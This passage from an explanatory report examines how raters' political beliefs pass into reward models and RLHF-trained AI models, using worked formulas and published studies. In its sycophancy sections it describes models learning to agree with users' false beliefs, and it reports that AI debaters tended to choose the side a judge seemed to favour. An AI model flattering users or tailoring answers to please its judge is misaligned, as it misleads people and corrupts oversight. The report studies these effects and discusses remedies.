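Carro and colleagues' voting results depend on both processes. After collecting their data, they sorted 216 participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and worked out how each group would have voted. When votes counted in proportion to confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. With plain majority votes, it rose from 43.1 to 62.5 percent (*p* = 0.028 for each).

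Voting did not help before the debate because a vote magnifies whatever most members already think. If three people judge independently and each is right with probability *p*, their majority is right with probability *p*² × (3 − 2*p*). This is about 65 percent for *p* = 0.6 but only about 35 percent for *p* = 0.4. The debates first had to change enough minds that individual members were right more than half the time.

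The members of these groups never met, and some of them also contributed to the result for single judges, so the voting figures don't independently confirm that result. Starting beliefs still mattered a great deal. With confidence-weighted votes, groups in which most people had started with the true general belief reached 86 percent, while the other groups reached 44 percent.

### Politically balanced crowds

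Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, tested averaging people's ratings without discussion. In the study, 1,128 Americans rated the accuracy of news articles from a set of 207, most of which Facebook's systems had flagged as doubtful. The raters saw only each article's headline and opening sentences, though half also saw the publisher's name. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article in full.

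The fact-checkers' ratings correlated at 0.62 with one another on average. When people saw the publisher's name, the average rating of eight of them, half Democrats and half Republicans, correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average. Without the name, the average rating of twelve people correlated at 0.57. Neither figure differed significantly from 0.62, and with the name, the average rating of 22 people exceeded it, at 0.66.

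The comparison makes the crowd look slightly better than it is, because the average of three fact-checkers' ratings is steadier than any one fact-checker's and so easier to agree with. By the usual formula, a fourth fact-checker as good as the others should correlate with that average at about 0.72. The crowd's result is still impressive, given that raters spent around 36 seconds on each article and ten ratings cost about 90 cents.

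Crowds of Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than crowds of Republicans did, even on non-political articles. But a crowd of 26 Democrats did not do significantly better than a balanced crowd of the same size. A developer who doesn't know which side is more accurate on a subject therefore risks little by hiring raters from both. Allen and colleagues also expected deliberate partisan distortion to be roughly equal on both sides and cancel out, though they didn't measure this directly.

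People can also correct one another without any political opponents present. In *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, Becker, Porter and Centola (2019) let people exchange beliefs about factual questions only with members of their own party. Their answers became more accurate, and the two parties moved closer together. Part of the improvement in a mixed group may therefore come from hearing other people's answers, whatever their party. However, Allen and colleagues cite evidence that balanced groups still outperform one-party groups.

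Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that exchanging answers can help or harm, depending on how far a few people dominate the exchange and how everyone's first estimates are distributed.

Becker's participants also had a reason to be accurate, which George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* calls an important condition. *Do you really believe that?* suggests how much this might matter. When asked about their attitudes, around 15 percent of the Republicans vehemently denied that temperatures had risen over the past century, and around 30 percent of the Democrats strongly denied a statistical link between an area's racial make-up and its crime rate. No such extreme groups appeared when participants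 had a financial incentive to estimate the figures correctly. The money may have made them more honest, or a question about a number may leave less room for expressing loyalties than a question about attitudes.

### When the panel talks

In one of Carro and colleagues' experiments, people read a debate and then discussed it online in groups of two to four for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after it, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Discussion had made mock jurors better at ignoring inadmissible evidence, but those jurors could remind each other of a rule, while the people judging these debates had only their own opinions to share.

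Carro and colleagues also put AI judges on panels and used prompts to give them true or false general beliefs. Every panel, whether "uniform" or "diverse", contained opposed beliefs, split two to one in panels of three and four to three in panels of seven. In uniform panels every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, while diverse panels combined several companies' models and gave each judge an invented personal background.

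Judges who were outnumbered after the debate often gave way during the discussion:

| Panel | Outnumbered judges who gave up a right answer | Outnumbered judges who gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 3 judges | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Uniform, 7 judges | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Diverse, 3 judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Diverse, 7 judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In uniform panels, judges with the right answer changed it more often than judges with the wrong one, while in diverse panels they changed it less often. The reversal is clear for panels of seven (*p* < 0.001) but could be chance for panels of three (*p* = 0.21). Discussion raised the accuracy of diverse seven-judge panels from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. The accuracy of uniform seven-judge panels fell from 50.9 to 48.1 percent, not a significant change. When uniform panels of three had to reach a consensus, their accuracy dropped from 49 to 44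 percent.

One plausible reason is that copies of a model share its blind spots, so an argument that misleads one tends to mislead the rest. The experiment didn't separate the effect of the different models from that of the different backgrounds, and it provides little evidence about people with different politics.

*The wisdom of polarized crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2019) analysed millions of Wikipedia edits and found that politically diverse teams of editors produced better articles than one-sided or moderate teams. The editors chose what to work on, so a mixed team may partly be a sign that many people care about the article. They also wrote together, which gives opponents more chance to improve each other's work than a short chat before a vote does.

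A developer who wants a panel to discuss AI answers can at least have each member record a score first. That keeps the independent judgements in case the discussion only leads members to conform.

### Requiring agreement across camps

A balanced panel requires the developer to know each rater's politics. The social network X avoids this in Community Notes, a system in which volunteers write corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), the system predicts each rating with this formula:

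rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

The system estimates all of these from past ratings. People who tend to like the same notes get similar positions, which often follow political lines, although the system is not given the raters' beliefs. The formula closely resembles the one for ratings of AI answers, with a note's helpfulness in place of quality and the product of the two positions in place of agreement.

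In a simplified example of the formula, "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, the two camps are at positions +1 and −1, and the average and leniency add up to 0.2. Everyone in the first camp rates note A helpful, and everyone in the second rates it unhelpful. The equations 0.2 + *h* + *p* = 1 and 0.2 + *h* − *p* = 0 then give note A a helpfulness *h* of 0.3 and a position *p* of 0.5. Note B is rated helpful by 70 percent of each camp, which gives it a helpfulness of 0.5 and a position of 0.

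Now suppose nine of every ten raters belong to the first camp. Note A gets 90 percent approval and note B gets 70 percent. Until February 2022, Community Notes chose notes by their share of favourable ratings, and at a threshold of 84 percent it would have published only note A. The present system would publish note B instead, because only note B has a helpfulness score of at least 0.40.

Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared 8,805 notes from before and after the switch. The raters' estimated positions became less sharply divided into two camps, including among people who had taken part in both periods. Contributors may have started rating opponents' notes more fairly because a banner told them that the majority would no longer decide. But they earn the right to write notes by rating in line with the eventual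 consensus, so they may have been predicting the outcome instead. Other changes at X could also have contributed.

It is less clear that the notes got better. Ten independent evaluators gave 80 later notes an average score of 28.8 and 80 earlier ones 15.5, but the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.155).

The rule also leaves many notes unpublished. Bertani and colleagues cite figures showing that only about 13 percent of posts with at least one note ever display one, and that the note appears on average 26 hours after the post. An accurate note can fail because one camp dislikes it. *Community Notes* (2025) cites a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which 74 percent of accurate notes about election misinformation never got enough agreement to appear.

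An AI developer could fit the same formula to raters' scores and train on the part that both camps share. It would need enough raters from each camp, and it would have to accept that some true but unpopular answers would score badly.

### From checkable facts to values

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions with an answer key. Carro and colleagues avoided politically polarised topics because those have no agreed answers. If a debate about abortion changed people's minds, nobody could say whether their judgement had improved.

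Debate may also work less well when no fact can settle the question. The debater who denied that supersonic airliners existed had to explain away Concorde. But two debaters who disagree about whether a given reduction in deaths justifies inconveniencing gun owners can both tell the truth throughout. The judge still has to weigh the deaths against the inconvenience, and may fall back on the values they started with.

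Hearing both sides doesn't necessarily make people fair judges of arguments. The students in Lord and colleagues' death-penalty experiment read one study for each side, with criticisms of both, and still rated the studies according to their own beliefs. The debate experiments measured whether judges found the right answer, not whether they would score two equally good arguments equally, which is what *b* stands for.

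Debate may also replace the rater's slant with the debaters'. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) checked which side each of four models consistently took on 145 moral dilemmas and contested opinions, then had the models debate them. The models were more persuasive when they defended the side they had taken. If two copies of a left-leaning model debated gun licensing, the left-leaning answer might therefore win more often than it deserved. The judge in this experiment was another AI model, so people may react differently. The models were also given a description of the judge, and when they could choose a side, they tended to pick the one the description suggested the judge would favour. A developer can prevent that by assigning the sides.

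Averaging the ratings of a mixed panel may bring the result closer to the truth on a factual question, because the two camps may err in opposite directions. On a question of values, the average only shows where the panel stands, and a panel from another country would have a different average. Balanced panels are still useful if the developer asks raters how good an argument is rather than which values are right, because the effects of their opposing beliefs can still cancel out.

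Some platforms already judge opinions by their support across opposing camps. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) describes this practice on Pol.is, a website where people vote on one another's proposals. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) scores each statement by the lower of its approval rates in two groups. A statement with 90 percent approval in one group and 10 percent in the other scores 10 percent, while one with 60 and 55 percent scores 55 percent.

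The analysis suggests that success across groups under such a rule may depend more on offering concrete solutions than on making vague statements that each side can read in its own way. The rule suits a public consultation but is awkward for rating AI answers, because a well-argued case for or against gun licensing would score lower than a mediocre compromise that both camps could accept.

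## How a rating bias is learned and enlarged in training

Instructions, masking and mixed panels may each leave some of the effect of raters' beliefs in place, and whatever remains goes into the preference data. Training can then enlarge it. In a small worked example, the raters lean only moderately towards their own side, but almost every answer from the trained model favours the majority's side.

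### From beliefs to choices

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for predicting which of two options somebody will choose. Each answer has a utility *u*, a number for how much it appeals to the rater. The chance that the rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

P(answer 1 wins) = σ(*u*₁ − *u*₂), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Two answers with the same utility each win half the time. An answer with a lead of 1 in utility wins 73 percent of comparisons, and one with a lead of 3 wins 95 percent. As Lambert notes, only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to both utilities doesn't change how often each wins. Conversely, if an answer wins a share *w* of comparisons, its lead is ln(*w* / (1 − *w*)), the natural logarithm of its odds.

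Suppose a rater's utility for an answer about gun licensing is

*u* = quality + β × agreement

where agreement is +1 if the answer takes the rater's side and −1 if it takes the other. Two equally good answers on opposite sides then differ by 2β. This is the belief effect *b* again, but on the scale of utilities instead of in rating points.

Suppose β is 0.5, an invented value. When two answers are equally good, a supporter of licensing picks the one that favours it with probability σ(1), or 73.1 percent, and an opponent picks that answer 26.9 percent of the time. This bias is moderate, since both raters still choose the other side's answer more than a quarter of the time.

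### From choices to a learned reward

If 70 percent of the raters support licensing, the share of comparisons that the favourable answer wins is

0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.269 = 0.59

The developer fits the reward model's scores to these choices. With enough data, the model will score the favourable answer higher by ln(0.592 / 0.408), or about 0.37.

Supporters put the favourable answer ahead by 1 and opponents put it behind by 1, so no rater in the pool sees a gap of 0.37. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, say that fitting one Bradley-Terry model to people who disagree produces the utilities of a "mythical" user. The choices also don't show that the 0.37 comes from belief. If every rater ignored the position each answer takes and the favourable answer were better by 0.37, it would win the same 59 percent of comparisons.

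Taking a majority vote first makes the gap larger. If five randomly chosen raters judge each pair and the developer keeps only the majority's choice, the favourable answer wins in 67 percent of pairs, and the learned gap rises to about 0.71.

### From a small gap to a one-sided model

In the last stage, the developer trains the AI model to write answers that score well, but subtracts a penalty from the score for moving away from the starting model. Without a penalty, the model may start writing nonsense that gets high scores. According to Lambert, most implementations in 2026 base the penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

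Suppose the model can give only the two answers. It gives the favourable one with probability *p*₀ before training and *p* afterwards. If that answer's reward is higher by Δ and the penalty has strength λ, training maximises

*p*Δ − λ[*p* ln(*p*/*p*₀) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*₀))]

Setting the derivative with respect to *p* to zero gives

*p*/(1 − *p*) = *p*₀/(1 − *p*₀) × e^(Δ/λ)

So training multiplies the odds of the favourable answer by e^(Δ/λ). With a reward gap Δ of 0.37 and a penalty weight λ of 0.1, the factor is e^3.7, or about 40, and a model that started at 50:50 ends up giving the favourable answer about 98 percent of the time. The penalty is too small to prevent this, because going from 50 to 98 percent raises the expected reward by about 0.18 and adds a penalty of only 0.06.

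The result depends on both the penalty and the starting model. This table gives the share of favourable answers after training:

| Penalty strength | Start at 20% | Start at 50% | Start at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 59% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 68% | 89% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 98% | 99% |

If the penalty is 1 and the model is equally likely to give either answer before training, the trained model gives the favored answer 59 percent of the time, as often as raters choose it. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that the two rates match in general under these conditions and usually differ otherwise. In the extreme case, which they call "preference collapse", the model's answers barely reflect the minority's preference. In their simplest example, 51 percent of raters prefer one of two answers, and a model trained with no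 penalty gives only that answer.

Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty, which rewards variety so that the model's answers match the raters' choices. In tests on two small models, it reduced the mismatch by 29 and 41 percent. In the licensing example, a perfect match would leave the model at 59 percent instead of 98, which would stop the bias from growing but wouldn't remove it.

Training also enlarges a much weaker belief effect. If β is 0.1, raters pick their own side's answer 55 percent of the time, and the favourable answer wins 52 percent of comparisons. With a penalty of 0.1, the trained model gives that answer 69 percent of the time. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular variant that skips the reward model, is equivalent to RLHF in the setting that Gölz and colleagues analyse.

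### How much quality the favoured side can lose

Belief can also make up for a worse answer. If the favourable answer is worse by *d*, it wins a share of

0.7 × σ(1 − *d*) + 0.3 × σ(−1 − *d*)

This equals one half when *d* is about 0.45. At that value, supporters still choose the answer 63 percent of the time and opponents 19 percent. People with no view on licensing would choose it only 39 percent of the time, but the reward model learns to score the two answers equally.

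Training favours a worse answer if the gap in quality is smaller than the advantage the answer gets from the raters' bias. An answer that is worse by 0.3 still wins 53 percent of comparisons, which gives it a learned lead of 0.13. With a penalty of 0.1, a model that initially gave each answer half the time would give the worse one 78 percent of the time after training.

The developer may not notice, because the ratings can improve at the same time. A model that starts out writing strong and weak answers on both sides will learn to avoid the weak answers and most answers on the minority's side. A second panel won't reveal the problem if 70 percent of its members also support licensing. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make a similar point that testing a reward model on ratings held back from training can't detect a bias shared by the raters who supplied both sets.

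A model that gives most people the answer they prefer may still not maximize average satisfaction, because people's choices barely reflect how strongly they feel once their preference is clear. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer answer A by 2 units of utility, and 40 percent prefer answer B by 5. B gives the higher average utility, but A wins 53 percent of comparisons, because people choose their preferred answer 88 percent of the time when it leads by 2 and only slightly more often, 99 percent, when it leads by 5.

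Gölz and colleagues show that if utilities can differ by up to 5 and each person makes one comparison, no training method can guarantee more than about 40 percent of the best achievable average utility. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average, reaches that limit. Standard RLHF can do far worse when the penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. These are worst cases, and the loss may be much smaller with ordinary preference data.

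### Why balancing the raters cures slant but not sycophancy

With equal numbers of supporters and opponents, the favourable answer wins 0.5 × 0.731 + 0.5 × 0.269, or half, of the comparisons. The learned gap is zero, so a model that starts at 50:50 stays there after training. The biases cancel only if the two camps are also equally biased. If β is 1 among opponents and 0.5 among supporters, the trained model gives the answer against licensing 95 percent of the time.

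So far, the raters have judged answers to other people's questions. When users rate answers to their own questions, each question may also show which side the user is on. In that case, users in both camps prefer the answer on their own side by 2β, or 1.0, and no opposing camp cancels this preference. The reward model scores each answer together with its prompt, so it can learn to favor the answer on the user's side.

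| Who rates the answers | Supporters : opponents | Answer with the higher reward | Learned gap | Share of the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who didn't ask | 70:30 | In favour of licensing | 0.37 | 98% |
| People who didn't ask | 50:50 | Neither | 0 | 50% |
| The users who asked | Any mix | On the user's side | 1.0 | Over 99.9% |

The reward model can learn a gap even if the prompt doesn't state the user's side. If the wording correctly hints at the side for only 80 percent of users, the learned gap is still 0.57, and the model follows the hint more than 99 percent of the time. If the wording gives no hint, the reward model can learn only the average preference of all users, and a balanced mix of users again produces no gap.

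Balancing the pool therefore removes slant in this example, but reducing sycophancy requires having someone other than the user rate the answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) conjectures that models become more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also rate the answers. This would fit the finding of Sharma and colleagues, whose raters were judging their own chats, that matching the user's views helped predict which answers raters chose. Separate raters may not solve the whole problem, since, as Shapira and colleagues point out, a rater who doesn't share the user's belief might still prefer a reply because it seems kinder to the user.

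Serving users differently is sometimes appropriate. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) describe two equally common types of user with opposite tastes. A model that treats everyone alike can achieve only half the possible satisfaction, while one that recognises each type can satisfy everybody. They also used people's ratings of four coffees to test a training method that takes account of users' groups. For the worst-served group, the best single mix of coffees would have been 8 percent more satisfying than what the method chose, compared with 28 percent for a method that ignored groups. That is an improvement for coffee, but if the question is whether licensing reduces homicides, tailoring the answer to each group's preference is sycophancy. People's choices alone don't distinguish the two cases.

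### When training makes a model more sycophantic

A real model can write countless answers to the same prompt, and their rewards vary for many reasons besides agreement. Shapira and colleagues worked out what happens then. They define sycophancy as agreeing with a false belief that the prompt reveals. Let *A* be 1 if an answer agrees with that belief and 0 if it corrects it, and let *r* be the answer's learned reward. Training to the optimum changes the probability of agreement by

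Cov(*A*, e^(*r*/λ)) / E[e^(*r*/λ)]

Here E is the average over the starting model's answers, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Sycophancy therefore increases if the starting model's agreeing answers tend to have a larger e^(*r*/λ) than its other answers. With only two possible answers, the formula gives the same results as the licensing example.

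If the penalty is strong enough to allow only small changes, agreement rises when agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. With a weaker penalty, the highest rewards matter more. Suppose, following a counterexample by Shapira and colleagues, that every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while 90 percent of corrections have a reward of 0 and 10 percent have a reward of 3, for an average of 0.3. A model that starts out agreeing half the time will agree 55 percent of the time if the penalty is 2, but only 15 percent if it is 0.5, because the weaker penalty lets the model shift much further toward the few corrections with a reward of 3. The opposite could happen if a few agreeing answers had exceptionally high rewards.

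The effect of training also depends on the starting model. If that model agrees with a false belief only once in 1,000 answers, training with a gap of 0.37 and a penalty of 0.1 raises this to just 4 percent. Shapira and colleagues say that a confident starting model effectively eliminates the problem, but that depends on the size of the gap. With the same penalty, a gap of 1.0 would raise agreement to 96 percent.

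Shapira and colleagues then tested three public reward models on factual questions to which the user had added a wrong guess or an unjustified objection. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that gave the correct information. The answers that agreed with the user got the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, even though the largest model was more than ten times the size of the smallest.

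The researchers also had a different model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts. The measured gaps may partly reflect style, because the instructions for writing the two kinds of answer differed and the researchers didn't control for length or warmth.

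### Correcting the reward

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. The amount should be just large enough to keep agreement from rising above its level in the starting model. They prove that, of all the ways to prevent that rise, this one changes the outcome of ordinary training the least. In the example where users rate their own answers, the right amount is 1.0, which is the whole learned gap, and the model stays at 50:50.

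To use the correction, a developer needs to detect agreement reliably, which is difficult when a user only hints at a belief or an answer endorses it weakly. Training may also exploit the detector's mistakes, as it does a reward model's. Shapira and colleagues didn't test their own version, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a similar signal reduced sycophancy.

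The correction also applies only to false beliefs, so a developer can't use it to decide how often a model should side with a user who thinks that gun rights outweigh a small reduction in deaths. A developer could try to correct slant in the same way, by subtracting 0.37 from the score of every answer in favour of licensing, but this would penalise quality if those answers scored higher because their evidence was better.

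### Auditing for bias from raters' working conditions

Raters might also share influences other than beliefs. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that people who rate answers under sustained strain come to prefer replies that validate the user's feelings at once and put off practical advice. If strain affects 20 percent of the ratings and makes the validating reply 15 percentage points more likely to win in those ratings, its overall share of wins rises from 50 to 53 percent, which produces a learned gap of 0.12. With a penalty of 0.1, a model that initially gave the validating reply half the time would end up giving it 77 percent of the time.

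Hiring more raters under the same conditions wouldn't remove this shared error. Shared conditions can also reduce how much information a large workforce provides. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide as much information as about 48 independent raters.

They derive five predictions from their hypothesis:

- The longer raters are exposed to distressing content, the more they prefer unconditional validation.
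- Models show the pattern most clearly on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least on neutral questions.
- Models trained by different workforces, under different conditions, differ most on emotional prompts.
- Affected models offer much more validation than practical redirection.
- On borderline safety prompts, affected models offer support more often than a stock refusal.

Only developers have the records needed to test the first prediction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit that outsiders could use to look for the pattern. It has 200 prompts: 50 about trauma, 50 about loneliness, 50 neutral ones and 50 on the border between emotional support and a safety refusal. An auditor would collect at least five replies to each prompt from every model and measure features such as how early validation appears and how often replies suggest outside help.

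The researchers plan to test these measures on three successive training stages of Tülu 3 8B, an openly documented model, but report no results yet. Even a clear pattern wouldn't show that strain had caused it. GPT-4o, not human workers, rated the newly generated answers for the preference-training stage.

A similar audit could look for a belief effect by comparing a model's answers to contested and neutral questions before and after preference training. A lean that appeared only on the contested questions would fit the licensing example. To rule out other causes, the auditor would still need to know what the raters believed.

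### What the example leaves out

The licensing example assumes unlimited data, but few prompts may concern any one political question. With 100 comparisons about licensing, chance could easily put the favourable answer's share of wins anywhere between 50 and 69 percent, so the learned gap could be anything from zero to 0.8. The reward model would then rely partly on what it had learned from other subjects, which could dilute the bias or spread a lean from one issue to another. Some reward models have a measurable political slant, so a shortage of political prompts evidently doesn't always prevent such a slant.

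The example also leaves out careless ratings. If raters chose at random in a fifth of all comparisons, the learned gap would shrink from 0.37 to 0.30. The trained model would still give the favourable answer 95 percent of the time, because the low penalty enlarges even the smaller gap.

The quality of the starting model's answers may also vary with the position they take. If the model argues better for licensing than against it, the learned reward will favor pro-licensing answers partly for their quality and partly because of raters' beliefs. If it argues better against licensing, the difference in quality will offset some or all of the effect of those beliefs.

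Developers sometimes stop training before the model reaches the optimum. If they stopped when the log-odds had moved half as far as in the example, the model would give the favourable answer 87 percent of the time. Xiao and colleagues conclude that early stopping reduces this kind of distortion but can't eliminate it, because the model is still moving towards a biased target.

A real model can also write a balanced answer. Suppose this answer has an agreement of 0 and the same quality as the other two. A model that starts out giving all three equally often then ends up favouring licensing about 85 percent of the time, giving the balanced answer 13 percent and opposing licensing 2 percent. But if raters thought the balanced answer was better by only about 0.2, the model would give it as often as the answer favouring licensing. This may well happen in practice, since the students in Song and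 colleagues' study trusted a balanced chatbot at least as much as one that took their side.

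## What models trained on different raters show

In the licensing example, raters' beliefs pass easily into the model, but little else in the example could make a model lean. Real models do lean. In Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all of them as left-leaning. To find out whether raters are responsible, a researcher could train copies of the same model on ratings from different political groups and compare the results. Ali and colleagues have done this, although they didn't measure political slant.

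### Liberal and conservative raters

Ali and colleagues asked 1,095 American and German participants to rate five answers each to prompts about gender. Participants scored every answer on toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings in total. Many of the prompts, such as "Why are Australian women so aggressive and stupid?", came from tests meant to provoke bad answers. A small model without safety filtering wrote the answers.

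Participants said how strongly they agreed that an answer had each quality. This table compares conservatives with liberals by dividing the conservatives' odds of giving a higher rating by the liberals' odds, so 1 means no difference:

| Quality | Odds ratio | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 1.28 | 0.006 |
| Emotional awareness | 1.27 | 0.010 |
| Stereotypical bias | 1.04 | 0.67 |
| Helpfulness | 1.00 | 0.97 |
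| Toxicity | 0.94 | 0.50 |

The paper's abstract gives a difference of 27.9 percent for emotional awareness, but the full results give 27.1 percent for emotional awareness and 27.9 percent for sensitivity. Both are differences in odds, so the ratings were closer than the percentages suggest. If half of the liberals agreed that an answer was emotionally aware, an odds ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 56 percent of conservatives did. The gap between Black and white participants was larger, with odds ratios of 1.44 for emotional awareness and 1.58 for sensitivity.

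Helpfulness is probably the closest of the five to what developers usually ask raters to judge, and the political groups didn't differ on it. But as in the licensing example, equal averages don't rule out a belief effect.

The data might show whether raters' agreement with an answer affected their ratings. The model wrote the answers under five conditions, including answering as a Republican voter, answering as a believer in patriarchy, and focusing on equality. If conservatives preferred the Republican answers and liberals preferred the equality-focused ones, that would be fairly good evidence that agreement affected the ratings. The published analysis doesn't make this comparison.

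For the training experiment, Ali and colleagues took equal numbers of emotional-awareness ratings from liberals and conservatives. Only 208 participants were conservative, so each group supplied at most about 1,040 ratings. The researchers used DPO, the method that skips the reward model, to train seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, once on each group's ratings. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether the trained models' answers were emotionally aware. Models trained on liberals' ratings passed about 5 percentage points more often than those trained on conservatives' ratings (*p* = 0.010).

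One might have expected the opposite result, since conservatives had seen more emotional awareness in the original answers. If DPO only learns which of two answers a group rated higher, generous ratings alone can't explain the result, because adding a point to every rating wouldn't change what the model learns. In that case, the two groups must have ranked the answers differently, or one group must have ranked them more consistently.

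The difference could also come from the judge, GPT-4o-mini. If its standard of emotional awareness is closer to the liberal raters' standard, models trained on those raters' ratings will score better. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with GPT-4o-mini about 85 percent of the time, which isn't enough to rule out the judge as the source of a 5-point difference.

The groups' different ratings also don't show that either group failed to be impartial. Ali and colleagues defined emotional awareness as correctly identifying and considering the user's emotions. When a user is angry about women or about sexism, people with different values may reasonably disagree about how an answer should treat that anger.

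About a thousand ratings from different political groups were enough to produce measurably different models. Nobody tested whether the models also took different sides on abortion or gun control. Larger models trained on a mixture of data might be less affected by such ratings.

### Keeping disagreement in the data

Raters gave different scores for the same answer about 85 percent of the time, and Ali and colleagues also tested what a developer should do about this. They combined the toxicity ratings in five ways, trained the seven models on each version, and measured how far toxicity fell on a scale from 0 to 1:

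| Ratings used for training | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| The average for each answer | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
| One rater chosen at random | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating worked 53 percent better than taking a majority vote. Averaging did almost as well, even though it reduces the ratings to one number per answer, so having roughly three times as many ratings to train on probably doesn't explain most of the improvement. Averages seem to help because they retain some of the disagreement. If three people rate an answer 5, 5 and 1, the rounded average is 4, whereas the majority rating is 5, the same as if all three had rated it 5.

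In the licensing example, a majority vote nearly doubled the advantage the reward model gave the larger camp's answer. Ali and colleagues' result is another reason to avoid majority votes, but it concerns toxicity, so it can't confirm that keeping disagreement reduces political slant.

### Reward models that lean without political ratings

A model can also lean left or right for reasons unrelated to its raters' politics. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, first tested three public reward models trained on ordinary preference data. They used 13,855 pairs, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. All three models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

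We would expect that result if left-leaning raters had rewarded answers they agreed with. But Fulay and colleagues then trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using four datasets that included school science questions and facts from Wikipedia. They searched the datasets for political content and removed the little they found. They trained three sizes of model on each dataset, and the reward models still preferred the left-leaning statements in eleven of the twelve combinations.

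Raters' opinions about trade unions or immigration are very unlikely to have entered those reward models through lists of scientific facts. One possible explanation for the lean is writing style. If words like "not" are more common in both false statements and right-leaning ones, a reward model that learns to give false statements lower scores will also give right-leaning statements lower scores. Fulay and colleagues checked this with a much simpler model that looked only at short sequences of words. The simpler model showed a similar lean for one collection, a set of basic facts written by AI, but not for the other three.

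Left-leaning statements may be more accurate on some subjects, most obviously climate change, but accuracy seems unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The truth-trained reward models leaned furthest left on labour unions, and they preferred the conservative statements slightly on taxation and more clearly on the death penalty. Another possible explanation is that GPT-3.5 Turbo, which wrote the political statements, made the left's case sound better.

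The experiment shows that a left-leaning reward model isn't proof of left-leaning raters. But the raters' beliefs could also have contributed to the lean of the ordinary reward models.

### What the model has learned before anyone rates it

The truth-trained reward models may have got their lean from the text used in earlier training. They started from Pythia, a family of models trained on a public text collection called The Pile. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) reports about 2.5 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in a sample from The Pile.

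They also used AI classifiers to sort the training documents of two other open models, Falcon 2 and OLMo 3, into left, right and neutral. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The ratio was between 1.7 and 2.6 to 1 in the text for pretraining, the stage before post-training. In OLMo 3's post-training data, which its makers have also published, the ratio was 4.5 to 1 in the preference data and 6.3 to 1 in the example answers. Political documents made up only around 5 percent of the pretraining text and 2.5 percent of the post-training data.

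Ceron and colleagues then asked the models about 239 policy statements from European voting-advice websites. OLMo 3 favoured the same side in each of the eight policy areas before and after post-training, though in two areas the lean before post-training was too weak to be certain. The base model, which had only been through pretraining, already supported more social welfare and environmental protection before anyone had rated its answers.

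The models' positions in the eight areas also correlated with the balance of opinion in their training data, at 0.88 on average. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the collections of training data lean much the same way on the same issues. A model that got its political positions from just one collection would still match the others.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about a different kind of lean. They had seven base models and their finished chat versions read short accounts of conflicts between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and choose which country had acted more justifiably. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed the most between its base and chat versions. The base model's average preference was equivalent to siding with China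 46 percent of the time, and the chat version's was equivalent to doing so 95 percent of the time.

In six of the seven families, post-training moved the model in the direction associated with its maker's country or region. This would happen by chance about one time in eight. Qwen was the only Chinese model that ended up clearly favouring China. Bladon and Bent also accept that the base models might have had preferences that a forced choice between A and B didn't reveal.

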